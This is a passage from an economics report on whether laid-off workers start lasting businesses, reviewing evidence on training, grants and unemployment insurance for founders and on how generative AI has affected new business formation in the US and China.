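Some founders later return to employment, and having run a business may lower their pay. In Brazil, Dal-Ri found that high earners who returned to a job without opening a business were paid about 25% less than before, after allowing for pay changes among similar workers who hadn't been laid off. Those who had opened a small business first were paid about a third less. Opening a business made no clear difference for low earners, partly because the minimum wage limits how far their pay can fall.

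The high earners' skills may have faded away from their old work. The simplified Brazilian format mainly covered trades that don't require a degree, such as hairdressing and gardening, so a former manager who used it had probably stopped managing people. But the managers who turned to self-employment may also have been weaker to begin with, and Dal-Ri treats the result as a correlation.

Most displaced founders don't seem to return quickly to working for someone else, at least in Sweden. Nykvist (2008), in *The Effects of Displacement on Self-employment Survival*, followed people who had lost jobs in closures and downsizing in 1987 and 1988, for up to eleven years. Those who went into business were less likely to leave it for a job than similar founders who hadn't been displaced, and no more likely to become unemployed.

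That is some evidence against the idea that pushed founders will return to employment when better jobs turn up. One explanation is that better jobs were often unavailable. Earlier research that Nykvist cites, using the same Swedish data, found that eleven years after losing their jobs, married men who were working again still earned 7.5% less than they otherwise would have. If the jobs open to a founder remain that poor, staying in business can be sensible even when it pays badly, so a long-lived business isn't necessarily profitable.

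Nykvist had also expected displacement to draw less capable people into business, and more of them to fail and become unemployed. The unemployment figures don't show this. However, she studied people who started a business in the same year they lost their job, partly to leave out those who did so only because they had no other option. Her findings may not apply to someone who starts freelancing after a year of rejected job applications.

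## Do money and training help unemployed people start lasting businesses?

A laid-off worker who never starts a business may lack money, knowledge or customers, or be unwilling to risk her savings. AI can give her advice and do some work she would otherwise pay for, but it can't cover her rent while she looks for customers. How much it could help depends on which obstacle is stopping her. Governments have tried giving unemployed people training, grants and protection against failure, with quite different results.

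### Do richer people start more businesses?

In the United States, only the richest 5% of people started businesses at a clearly higher rate than others, according to *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (Hurst and Lusardi, 2004). If a lack of money kept people out of business, the rate should also rise with wealth among everyone else. Wealth also mattered no more in industries that are expensive to enter than in cheap ones. Hurst and Lusardi concluded that borrowing limits don't deter most small businesses from forming.

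Fairlie and Krashinsky attributed this flat pattern to mixing people who had lost jobs with everyone else. They used the same household survey but chose years in which it also recorded job losses. About 9% of people who had lost a job were self-employed a year later, compared with 3% of the others. About 60% of those who had lost a job were in the poorest 40% of the whole sample.

Invented numbers show how mixing the groups can hide the effect of wealth.

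| | 1,000 poorer people | 1,000 richer people |
|---|---|---|
| Job losers | 14 of 200 start a business (7%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Everyone else | 16 of 800 (2%) | 24 of 950 (2.5%) |
| Total | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Richer people are more likely to start a business in both rows, but the totals are identical because the poorer group contains four times as many people who lost their jobs.

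In the real data, the pattern is clearest when wealth is measured by home equity (the value of a house minus the mortgage). Among people who hadn't lost a job, 1.8% of those with the least home equity became self-employed, compared with 2.8% of those between the 80th and 95th percentiles. Among job losers, the rates for the same two groups were 5.7% and 12.4%.

The results for total wealth are weaker. Only 134 job losers in that sample became self-employed, and below the richest 5% their rates of entering self-employment did not differ significantly by wealth. The survey recorded home equity in many more years, which gave a much larger sample. There, people with more home equity started more businesses even when the two groups were combined, so combining the groups can't fully explain the disagreement.

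Richer people may also have more talent or better contacts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of money. Rising house prices help because they make homeowners richer regardless of their talent for business. Hurst and Lusardi compared broad regions and found no effect. Fairlie and Krashinsky later compared individual cities, using data from 1993 to 2004, and found that people were more likely to become self-employed where house prices had risen unexpectedly, even after allowing for changes in the local economy.

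The dispute isn't settled, but Fairlie and Krashinsky's results are more relevant to displaced workers because they cover job losers separately. They suggest that money matters, though it can't be the only obstacle, since about seven in eight job losers with a lot of home equity did not become self-employed.

Savings can pay for equipment, and for living expenses if the business fails. The higher rate of starting businesses among wealthier people who lose their jobs could therefore mean that poorer ones can't borrow enough, or that they can't afford to fail. A loan would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

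### Insurance against failure

A French reform is a good test of whether the risk of failure deters unemployed people from starting businesses. Before the reform, those who started a business lost their remaining unemployment benefits, even if the business soon closed. The unions and employers' organizations that run the insurance system agreed to change this in 2001, and the new rules became widely known during 2002. Founders could now claim benefits while their business earned little, and they kept their right to any unused benefits for up to three years in case it failed.

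The reform helps people who don't know how their business will do. Suppose an unemployed bookkeeper receives €1,200 a month in benefits. If her new business makes €500 a month, she still gets €700 in benefits. If it makes €2,000, she gets no benefits but keeps her right to them for later. Someone certain to make €2,000 gains nothing from the reform because she would never need the benefits, and someone certain to make €500 has no financial reason to start because she would end up with €1,200 either way.

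*Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) compared industries where sole proprietors were common with industries where they were rare. Unemployed founders usually register as sole proprietors, so the reform should have had the most effect in industries that already had many of them, such as taxi driving and personal services. After the reform, the number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest share of sole proprietors than in the quarter with the lowest.

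The researchers estimate that unemployed people across France started about 5,700 firms a month in 2002 and 9,000 a month in 2006. That increase is about as large as the whole rise in French firm creation between early 2003 and 2005. The figures are approximate because the researchers took the number of founders who claimed a separate subsidy and used a survey to scale it up.

The additional firms started smaller than earlier ones, but they grew about as fast and were no more likely to fail. Their founders had similar education. The insurance therefore does not seem to have attracted mainly people with poor ideas who had little left to lose, which fits the risk version of the occupational choice model. Hombert and colleagues rejected another explanation, that the benefits had simply made it easier to borrow.

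The additional firms took business from existing small ones. Employment at established firms with up to five employees fell by 2.6 percentage points in the most affected industries relative to the least affected, which offset most of the jobs the new firms created. The new firms produced about €7,000 more value added per worker each year than the shrinking firms, so the economy as a whole probably gained. But the owner of an established plumbing firm may have lost customers to an unemployed plumber whom the insurance had helped to start a business.

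These results cover firms, not founders' incomes, so a business that survived may still have paid its owner badly. France may also have had unusually many capable people ready to start businesses when the reform came. In 2002, about 32% of its unemployed had been out of work for less than three months, compared with more than half in the United States, and Hombert and colleagues think many of the French unemployed were highly skilled.

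### Free training without money

The US government tested training alone in Project GATE (Growing America through Entrepreneurship). Between 2003 and 2005, 4,197 people who wanted to start or improve a business applied for free help, and a lottery decided who would get it. More than half of the applicants were unemployed. *Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman, 2014) analyzed their outcomes over the next five years.

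The winners began with a personal assessment and could then take classes or meet an experienced business consultant. Topics included business plans, marketing, accounting and how to get a loan. The help cost about $1,321 per person. Of those who received training, 52% called it "very useful" and another 34% "somewhat useful".

The losers could still find training elsewhere, and 44% of them did so within six months, compared with 81% of the winners. This affects how to read the results. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2012) reported that winning the lottery raised business ownership by about 5 percentage points after six months. But winning had increased the share of people with any training by only 37 points. The effect on people who took training because they won is therefore

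effect of training = effect of the offer ÷ increase in training = 5 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 13.5 points.

The later version puts it at 13.4 points, which is large given that 35.9% of the losers owned a business by then.

After 18 months, the estimated effect on business ownership was 6.9 percentage points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and after five years the two groups owned businesses at nearly the same rate. Training may have led some people to start sooner, since the ownership rate among those not selected for training rose to 40.9% by the second survey. But over the five years, the trained group did not spend measurably longer in business than the other group.

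Fairlie and colleagues also found no effect on sales, hiring, household income or work satisfaction in any of the three surveys. The income estimates are too imprecise to rule out sizable gains or losses. The early effect on ownership was larger for unemployed applicants than for employed ones, but it also disappeared.

Training did lead more people to write business plans. Winners were 13 percentage points more likely to have written one after six months, and the difference lasted. But they were no more likely to apply for a loan, and training did not increase the money invested in their businesses, so founders who couldn't afford to carry out a better plan would have gained little from it.

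Other researchers read the trial more favorably. Benus and Michaelides (2010), in *Are Self-Employment Training Programs Effective?*, focused on the unemployed participants and found some evidence of long-run gains in business starts, employment and earnings. The official evaluation calculated a net loss of $1,891 but still concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs. It argued that participants had underreported their earnings and that the calculation left out jobs created for other people. Fairlie and colleagues, however, found no increase in the number of employees per participant, and they think the official total looked higher partly because more of the winners answered the surveys.

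A second trial, GATE II, enrolled only unemployed people. In North Carolina, it randomly assigned 1,175 people, and counselors advised some applicants with unworkable plans to look for a job instead. A review by the U.S. Department of Labor reports no statistically significant effect on employment or earnings there. *From unemployment to self-employment* (Michaelides and Davis, 2020) examines training in a strong economy and during the Great Recession. In both periods, more people became self-employed, but a drop in the number with regular jobs offset much or most of the gain. Some participants who started businesses would probably have found jobs without the training.

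Without the lottery, GATE would have looked like a success. Among applicants who lost the lottery, those who found training on their own did much better than those who didn't, even after Fairlie and colleagues adjusted for income, credit history, work experience and personality. They were probably more determined to begin with. A survey showing that founders who use AI do better than founders who don't could be misleading for the same reason.

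### Grants and continued benefits

Germany has paid unemployed people to start businesses since 1986. Under the version introduced in 2006, a founder received her previous unemployment benefit plus €300 a month for nine months, and could then apply to receive the €300 for another six months. For someone whose benefit was €1,000 a month, the payments could total €13,500 (9 × €1,300 + 6 × €300). Part of that total replaced benefits she might have drawn anyway. Applicants needed a business plan that an outside body had checked.

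Recipients of the grant started roughly 40–60% of all new full-time businesses in Germany between 2006 and 2011, depending on the data source. *Catching up or Lagging Behind?* (Caliendo, Künn and Weissenberger, 2019) followed men who had started businesses in early 2009, comparing grant recipients with regular founders, who had not been unemployed just before starting.

| 40 months after starting | Grant recipients | Regular founders |
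|---|---|---|
| Still running the business full-time | 71% | 78% |
| Net income per hour, survivors | €14.40 | €21.00 |
| Survivors with employees | 45% | 67% |
| Average full-time equivalent employees, survivors | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Survivors who wanted a loan but didn't get one | 16% | 11% |

The recipients' businesses were less successful by these measures. The founders' starting characteristics, such as experience, industry and start-up capital, explain the whole difference in survival but not the difference in growth. Caliendo and colleagues attribute the difference in growth partly to worse access to capital and partly to less ambitious business strategies. The grant paid for living costs, but some recipients apparently still couldn't finance an expansion.

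Most unemployed people, though, don't have the option of starting a business from a good job, as regular founders do. After 40 months, only about 3% of the recipients were unemployed, and close to 20% had moved into jobs. Those still in business made about €2,800 a month after tax, only about €230 less than regular founders, although they seem to have worked longer hours. Caliendo and colleagues estimate that a typical male full-time employee took home about €2,000 a month, but the €2,800 figure excludes founders who had given up.

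The grant looks much better when its recipients are compared with other unemployed people. *Start-Up Subsidies for the Unemployed* (Caliendo and Künn, 2010) studied two earlier German schemes and found that over 80% of participants were in work five years later. The schemes helped most where people had poor job prospects. Germany made its grant much more restrictive at the end of 2011, but *New Evidence on Long-Term Effects of Start-Up Subsidies* (Caliendo and Tübbicke, 2019) still found large gains in employment and earnings up to 40 months after people entered the program.

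Caliendo and Tübbicke matched recipients with similar unemployed people who hadn't received the grant. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because recipients had a business idea, wanted to be self-employed and had persuaded somebody that the plan was sound, and matching may not account for all of that. GATE shows that such comparisons can badly overstate a program's effect, even with good data on the participants. The German gains are large and have appeared under several versions of the scheme, so the grant probably helped, but perhaps by less than estimated.

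Some randomized evidence supports combining money with training. Starting in 1989, Washington State and Massachusetts ran trials that gave people on unemployment insurance business training along with continued benefits or a lump sum. Fairlie and colleagues report that these trials increased self-employment, total earnings and job creation. The contrast with GATE suggests that the money mattered, though the trials also differed from GATE in when they ran and who could take part.

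In 1993 Congress allowed states to run similar programs, called Self-Employment Assistance, and in 1997 it made the option permanent. The programs have stayed small, and political support for them rests on thin evidence. In 2011 the New York Senate credited its state's program with over 4,000 jobs and $16 million in tax revenue. Those totals don't show how many participants would have started a business or found a job without the program.

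### What this implies for nearly free advice

GATE's participants liked and used the advice, but five years later they were no more likely to own a business. A chatbot can now explain a tax form or criticize a business plan for much less than GATE's $1,321 per person. Cheaper advice saves money, but it won't create lasting businesses if a lack of advice wasn't what stopped people.

AI might still help founders more than GATE did. The lottery winners received only about nine more hours of training than the losers in the first six months, while a founder can consult a chatbot every day. AI can also do some of the work itself. A consultant could explain bookkeeping to a GATE participant, but the participant still had to do the books or pay someone else to. So the trial is better evidence about AI as an adviser than about AI as a substitute for staff.

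AI can reduce the money a founder needs by lowering her business costs, but it usually doesn't lower her largest expense, which is her own living costs. Suppose a laid-off claims clerk has $20,000 in savings and living costs of $3,000 a month. Her business will earn nothing for its first nine months, and its overhead is $15,000 a year without AI or $5,000 with it. She could also receive $1,800 a month in benefits if the rules let her keep them.

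| | Needs for nine months | Has | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor benefits | $38,250 | $20,000 | $18,250 |
| AI only | $30,750 | $20,000 | $10,750 |
| Benefits only | $38,250 | $36,200 | $2,050 |
| Both | $30,750 | $36,200 | None |

In this example, AI saves her $7,500, but that makes the business possible only if she also has benefits to live on. A founder who gets paying clients in the first month might not need benefits, so having customers can matter more than benefits or savings from AI.

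The financing in OpenAI's proposal for new founders may well matter more than the shared AI tools, judging by the evidence from France and Germany. The form of that financing is also important. A loan would cover the clerk's first nine months, but she would still owe the money if her business failed, whereas the French founders could go back to their benefits.

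## Has generative AI created new businesses, and do displaced workers found them?

Americans filed 534,947 applications to start businesses in September 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). Most of the recent growth in applications comes from people who don't expect to hire anyone soon. *The Economy Explained* (2026), a July report from the payroll company Gusto, reported that total applications grew 15.6% over the previous year, while applications for businesses likely to become employers grew 5.2%.

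AI has probably contributed to this growth, though it's unclear how much. It's harder to tell whether laid-off workers are among the founders, because the best data on new businesses don't record why the owners left their last jobs.

### The rise in one-person businesses

Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, launched a research institute with a report that attributes the boom to AI. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reported that applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from likely employers had barely moved. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. In February 2026, the information, finance and professional services sectors accounted for 21% of all applications. If these are roughly the industries Nasdaq grouped together, their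 share of the growth in solo applications was about twice their share of all applications.

*The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), written for the payments company Stripe, argues that the new applications are mostly genuine. In 2020 a federal loan program gave people a reason to register businesses they didn't intend to run, but it stopped taking applications in May 2021 and no comparable subsidy exists now. New registrations have also risen since 2017 by about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. Growth sped up in all three countries in 2025, but more than half of the period since 2017 came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

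Tedeschi and colleagues also found that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year of joining than those that joined in 2023. But Stripe can't tell which of these businesses have employees, and very few freelancers make $1 million in their first year. The figure is good evidence against mass fraud, but it is little help in estimating what an ordinary one-person business earns.

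The figures for likely employers are less consistent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a Bank of America Institute finding that their applications rose 15.1% in the year to January 2026 rather than staying flat. A change in definition may explain part of the disagreement. In January 2026 the Census Bureau removed applications associated with internet sales from its likely-employer category and recalculated the earlier years, so analysts who downloaded the data before the change had different numbers from those who downloaded it afterward.

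### What an application measures

A business application is a request to the US tax authorities for an Employer Identification Number. Every business with employees needs one, as does every partnership and incorporated business. People who work for themselves under their own names often get one too, for example to open a business bank account, but many don't.

A laid-off claims clerk who freelances under her own name may therefore never file an application, while an accountant with a full-time job who registers a company to sell candles online files one even if she never makes a sale.

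The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) breaks down one month's applications.

| Applications filed in February 2026 | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 496,443 | 100% |
| Likely employers ("high-propensity") | 145,918 | 29% |
| Gave a date for paying first wages | 38,235 | 8% |
| Expected to have employees within a year | 28,994 | 6% |
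| Expected to have employees within two years | 39,399 | 8% |

The high-propensity group includes corporations, applicants who say they are hiring, and all applicants in certain industries, such as restaurants and doctors' offices. Even if every new employer came from this group, only about one in five of its members would hire anyone within a year.

The last two rows are forecasts. As of March 2026, the Census Bureau had counted actual employers only from applications filed up to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out. For later applications, it uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind is to lead to a business with a payroll. If founders who would once have hired an assistant now use AI instead, the model may predict too many employers.

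### Other reasons for the rise

Axios noted that tax changes had pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Monthly figures suggest these registrations could matter a lot. Between January and February 2026, retail business applications fell by 29.7%, or about 32,000, while applications across all industries fell by about 31,000. Retailers didn't stop using AI in February, so something else must have caused such a large drop. One possibility is that many online sellers had registered around the new year.

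Business applications had also jumped in 2020 and stayed high, well before ChatGPT was available. To separate AI's effect from the general trend, Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared the growth in applications across 19 US sectors from October 2022 to March 2026. Applications grew 46% in professional services, which have high AI exposure, but only 7% in construction, which has little, and fell 10% in transportation and warehousing. Professional services accounted for about 40% of the net increase across the 19 sectors.

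Gallacher's exposure index runs from −2.0 for agriculture to 2.0 for finance. On average, business applications grew about 15 percentage points more in a sector one point higher on the index. But applications in finance grew only 7%, so exposure is far from a perfect predictor of growth.

The timing fits AI fairly well. More exposed sectors were not pulling ahead in the two years before ChatGPT. They pulled ahead briefly in early 2023, fell back, and pulled ahead again from spring 2024. The gap was still growing in March 2026. Lingering effects of the pandemic would not obviously produce this pattern.

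Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Most jobs that AI can help with can be done from home, and someone who can work from home can start a business there cheaply. When Gallacher looked at 82 narrower industries and included both characteristics, how well an industry's work could be done from home predicted growth in business applications, and AI exposure no longer did. Gallacher replies that the two are nearly the same thing, since AI works on tasks that people do at a computer, so adjusting for one removes much of the other. That is a fair point, but it also means that industry data can't easily show which of the two caused the growth.

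Weak hiring could produce the same pattern again. By January 2026, displaced workers who found new jobs were taking pay cuts more often. If employers are also hiring less in exposed occupations, more people in exposed industries would start their own businesses even if AI didn't help those businesses. So a link between AI exposure and new businesses doesn't show whether people became founders because AI created opportunities or because it worsened their job options.

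Gallacher's results on hiring plans suggest that the new businesses are very small. In a sector at the middle of the exposure index, total business applications rose by about 13%, but applications that gave a date for paying wages fell by about 28%.

*2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports a Gusto survey of 1,051 people who started businesses in 2025. Of these, 60% used AI to help launch the business, twice the share two years earlier, and half said AI made the process significantly faster or cheaper. Only 3% said they probably would not have started without it.

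That 3% is small, but it could still account for a noticeable share of the growth in applications. If there were 100 applications last year and 115.6 this year, and 3% of this year's founders would not have started without AI, they would account for about 3.5 of the 15.6 extra applications, or over a fifth of the growth. People are also not very good at knowing what they would have done otherwise. A founder who says AI only saved her three months might have given up during those extra months without it.

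### New firms in exposed industries

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, give the most detailed account of AI's effect on new US firms. They measured exposure by what people use AI for, rather than by what experts think it could do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data on how often users ask for help with each of about 19,000 work tasks. The researchers used conversations from December 2024 to score each occupation, and then calculated

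industry exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the industry's workers × occupation's exposure).

Computer programmers score 0.588. If they made up 20% of an industry's workers and everyone else scored zero, the industry would score about 0.118. The actual score is close to that for software publishers, at 0.121, and is 0.0008 for coal mining.

Bena and colleagues split industries into a more exposed half and a less exposed half, then used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether the number of new firms grew faster in the more exposed half.

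The "exposed" half includes many industries in which AI does very little, because the dividing line is very low. Car dealerships, which rank near the middle, score 0.0039. Taxi and limousine services are the seventh most exposed industry, perhaps because ride-hailing companies employ programmers. But the results were similar when the researchers measured exposure with data from Microsoft's Copilot instead.

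The paper's two data sources give very different estimates of the effect on new firms. In the Census data, business applications grew 3.8% more in exposed sectors after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. In Data Axle, a commercial directory of businesses, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in exposed industries in 2023–2024, which is the paper's headline figure.

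The Census figure may be too low because it uses only about 20 broad sectors. Each sector mixes exposed and unexposed industries, which hides some of the difference between them. Data Axle's figures cover 286 narrower industries.

The 20% figure may also be too high, or at least may not describe the whole economy. The directory sample contains only about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau expects a single month's applications to produce about 29,000 employers. In a typical year, the median industry had seven new firms, and over a fifth of industries had none.

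To handle the zeros, the researchers analyzed the logarithm of one plus the number of new firms. On that scale, an industry that goes from no new firms to one counts as much as one that goes from 99 to 199. A few extra firms in tiny industries can therefore raise the estimate a lot. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 4% to 47%.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a method that handles zeros better for its main results. It found about 6% more new fast-growing startups, of the kind that attract venture capital, in exposed markets after ChatGPT's release. For the economy as a whole, a single-digit effect seems more plausible than 20%.

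Bena and colleagues also checked whether the extra firms had anything to do with AI. They had language models search the web for evidence on about 44,000 startups. After 2022, the share of startups that sold AI products or used AI internally rose most in the industries with the highest exposure. This makes it less likely that exposed industries grew for unrelated reasons, though AI was fashionable by then and a startup had every reason to advertise it. (Nearly all the startups that sold AI products relied on other companies' models.)

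The new firms were small. Startups in exposed fields had about 1.1 fewer employees at the end of their founding year than they otherwise would have, a drop of nearly 25% from the average of 4.6. One-person startups became much more common in exposed fields but not in others. Entry rose mainly outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with the most venture capital, which is somewhat encouraging for people without rich investors nearby.

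Despite the smaller teams, employment in firms under two years old rose 7.4% more in exposed industries. The other two headline figures imply a 10% fall in total employment, because there are 20% more firms and each has 25% fewer employees (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). The three figures come from different data, so they don't have to match. The 25% describes startups listed on Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, while the 7.4% comes from government employment records that also cover ordinary firms. Those records are the best of the three sources for counting jobs, but the 7.4% estimate is only significant at the 10% level, so the true effect could easily be zero.

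### Were the founders pushed?

Bena and colleagues conclude that opportunity, rather than layoffs, led these founders to start businesses. They matched startups to founders' LinkedIn profiles and looked at each founder's previous employer. Compared with other founders, those in exposed fields became more likely to come from companies in the top tenth for employment growth, but not measurably more likely to come from companies in the bottom tenth, which were usually shrinking. Their estimated pay before founding hadn't fallen either.

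The paper reports the difference between the two groups of founders. Its results without extra controls also show how each group changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2024, and those changes give a rather different impression.

| Change in the share of founders, in percentage points | Less exposed fields | More exposed fields | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from a fast-growing employer | −4.1 | +0.5 | +4.6 |
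| Came from a shrinking employer | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Took an estimated pay cut to start | +14.8 | +12.7 | −2.1 (not significant) |

Founders in exposed fields were about as likely as before to come from fast-growing employers, so the difference arose because other founders became less likely to come from them. Pay cuts also became much more common in both groups, which doesn't look like many people leaving for something better. But founders often accept low pay at first in the hope of a large gain later, so a pay cut doesn't prove that they were pushed out of their jobs.

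The lack of a significant result also doesn't show that AI had no effect. With the full set of controls, the estimated increase in the share of founders from shrinking employers is 2.7 points, on a base of about 10%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 6.8. AI could therefore have increased that share by two-thirds without this test detecting it. The estimated increase for fast-growing employers is 4.0 points, which is too close to the estimate for shrinking employers to say which is larger.

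Even a precise result would be only indirect evidence, because an employer's growth doesn't reliably show why a particular person left. A growing insurer can close its claims department while it hires engineers, and a shrinking company may shrink by not replacing people who resign. Even a sudden fall in headcount can reflect a merger rather than layoffs, as the Canadian research on mass layoffs found.

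The pay data have a similar weakness. Revelio Labs estimates each person's pay from job title, location and other profile details, so a founder who pays herself nothing can still appear in the data with a substantial salary.

The data also cover a narrow set of founders. Crunchbase lists companies that might interest investors. The researchers found LinkedIn profiles for the founders of about a third of the Crunchbase startups, and had information on the previous employer's growth for only 8,826 founders. The matched sample contains 42,537 startups founded over five years, while Americans file more than ten times as many business applications in a single month.

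Displaced workers who go into business mostly open businesses that Crunchbase would never list, such as a former claims clerk's freelance work processing claims for three small insurers. The paper's results would look the same even if AI had pushed 50,000 people like her into freelancing. So the paper supports the view that opportunity attracted many founders of technology startups, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of one-person businesses in general.

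Some of its other findings fit either explanation. After 2022, founders in exposed fields increasingly came from occupations with high AI exposure, such as programming. People in these occupations know what AI can do and where it is useful, but their jobs may also be getting scarcer, and Bena and colleagues acknowledge that this could have prompted some to leave.

Gusto surveyed more ordinary businesses and asked founders directly about their motives. Only 10% of Generation X founders (born between about 1965 and 1980) cited job loss, and that was the highest share of any generation. The most common motive overall, at 51%, was to build financial stability or an asset for the future, up from 42% a year earlier. That could reflect worry about losing a job, but it isn't the same as having lost one. Because Gusto is a payroll company, its survey may also miss many freelancers, who have no employees.

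### What workers did after leaving exposed startups

Gupta and colleagues instead followed people who left their jobs. They studied 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and used LinkedIn data to track who worked there through August 2025. For each startup, they calculated the share of work that generative AI could do, based on the jobs people held just before the release. The average was 31%.

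After the release, employment at a hypothetical startup whose work was entirely exposed fell by about 7.5% relative to one with no exposure. That implies a fall of 2–3% at a startup with typical exposure. The drop began within two quarters and lasted. Junior staff and people who carried out tasks, rather than managing others, lost the most jobs. Employment fell much more at startups whose founders had computer science degrees, by about 19% at full exposure, presumably because these founders knew how to use AI.

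Hiring barely changed, but departures rose by about a quarter. The larger and older firms in the payroll data instead hired fewer young people without dismissing more. Startups may give their employees less job security, and each salary is a large expense for a company with 11 people.

LinkedIn doesn't record whether someone resigned or lost the job, so Gupta and colleagues inferred it from what happened next. The extra leavers often went at least six months without a new job. Those who found one tended to move to lower-paid work and to occupations less exposed to AI. People who resign for a better offer don't usually spend months out of work or move to lower-paid jobs, so most of the extra departures were probably involuntary.

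Very few of these people founded companies. At full exposure, departures to start a firm rose by an estimated 1.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 56 in every 1,000 startup employees normally leave each quarter, and full exposure adds about 14. If the 1.5% is relative to normal departures, like most of the paper's other figures, fewer than one of those 14 extra leavers became a founder.

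This is the most direct evidence so far on whether workers displaced by generative AI become business owners, and it is discouraging. These workers should have been unusually well placed to start a business, because they had worked at a young company, had seen its founders up close, and often had technical skills. But most of the job losses were among junior staff, who tend to have fewer savings and contacts.

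The study could have missed some new owners. People may not update their profiles, and someone who freelances while looking for a job may list nothing, so the data would show her as out of work. Others may have called themselves consultants rather than founders. Casual self-employment may well have increased, but there's no sign that many of these workers started companies they were ready to announce.

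New startups replaced the lost jobs. Gupta and colleagues divided the country into 8,665 markets, each covering one industry in one state. In exposed markets, employment at newly founded startups rose by about 5%, and total startup employment fell by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. Venture capital firms that specialized in exposed markets made about 8% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller on average.

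These results are compatible with the 7.4% rise that Bena and colleagues found, because that figure covers only firms under two years old. Gupta and colleagues also counted the losses at existing startups.

A net effect on employment near zero can still leave the displaced workers worse off. The share of managers in exposed markets rose by half a percentage point, so the new jobs were somewhat more senior than the ones that disappeared. Suppose ten startups each dismiss a junior programmer, and two new startups are founded with five experienced people each. Total employment is unchanged, but the ten junior programmers may neither work at nor own any part of the new startups.

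At least one study, Bao, Lou and Sun's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurial Entry* (2025), suggests that AI may have pushed displaced people in the technology sector into starting businesses, according to a summary by Bena and colleagues. That is plausible for technology workers in particular, because a programmer who has lost her job can build a product on her own with AI and has little equipment to buy. The finding is tentative, though, and wouldn't necessarily apply to claims clerks or call center staff.

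### New firms in China

China's official register contains far more small firms than any startup database. *AI as "Co-founder"* covers 12.8 million firms that registered between 2021 and 2024. The researchers divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometers each. They classed a hexagon as having AI expertise if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. About 6% of hexagons met this test. They compared hexagons with and without this expertise in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release.

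OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but some people found ways to use it, and Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba soon released alternatives. After ChatGPT's release, areas with AI expertise gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas of the same city. This adds up to about 410,000 firms over two years, or 6% of all the firms that registered in China in that time.

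The 6% depends heavily on a few places with very large increases. When the researchers capped extreme values, the gain fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 firms per quarter, which would be 3% to 4.4% of national registrations. The calculation also assumes that AI had no effect in areas without patents. If people there also used AI to start businesses, the true total would be higher.

All of the gain came from small firms, those with less than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital. The number of larger new firms fell in the areas with AI expertise. Founders who had started a company in the previous three years also made their new one smaller. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI reduced the size at which a business makes sense. A change in the law may be part of the explanation. Since July 2024, shareholders in new limited companies have had to pay in their registered capital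 within five years, which gives founders a good reason to register less.

The share of new small firms with a first-time founder rose by about 2.5 percentage points more in areas with AI expertise than elsewhere. Across firms of all sizes, the difference was only 0.4 points. First-time founders were already the large majority. These figures don't measure whether AI helps them succeed.

This supports the ownership argument more than the American startup data does, since we would expect small firms and new founders if AI had made it easier for ordinary workers to start businesses. But the register doesn't show what the founders did before. The study also leaves out individual household businesses, a simpler legal form that many Chinese shopkeepers and tradespeople use. A laid-off worker who opened a food stall would probably choose that form and so would not appear in the data.

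The areas that gained most also had a lot of AI expertise, and were mainly in and around big cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. An engineer who leaves a technology company there to open an online business counts as a first-time founder, as does a bank clerk who starts one after losing his job, but the clerk is less likely to live near that expertise.

### Data from before the newest models

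Most of this evidence predates the AI systems of 2026. The new American firms in Bena and colleagues' directory data date from 2020 to 2024, the Chinese registrations end in December 2024, and Gupta and colleagues' records of workers end in August 2025. Early chatbots could draft a business plan or write some code, but the founder still had to combine the results. Gallacher suggests that business applications in exposed sectors may have grown faster since 2024 because AI agents can take over whole tasks, such as finding customers or launching software.

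If that's right, the effect on new businesses could be larger now than these studies found. The same agents could also displace more people, including experienced staff, who have more savings and clients than the junior workers in Gupta and colleagues' study and so might start businesses more often. But someone who lost her job to an AI agent in summer 2026 and registered a business in September would so far appear only in the Census Bureau's monthly count of applications, which doesn't record whether applicants had lost a job.

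## Does AI help inexperienced founders succeed?

Inexperienced founders might gain the most from AI, because it can supply knowledge they lack. But experienced founders might gain more, because they can tell which of its suggestions will work.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 articles, reports that in experiments on well-defined tasks such as writing and customer service, the weakest performers tend to improve most with AI. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on a set task. The gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the less educated people had relied on AI for the skill rather than learned it.

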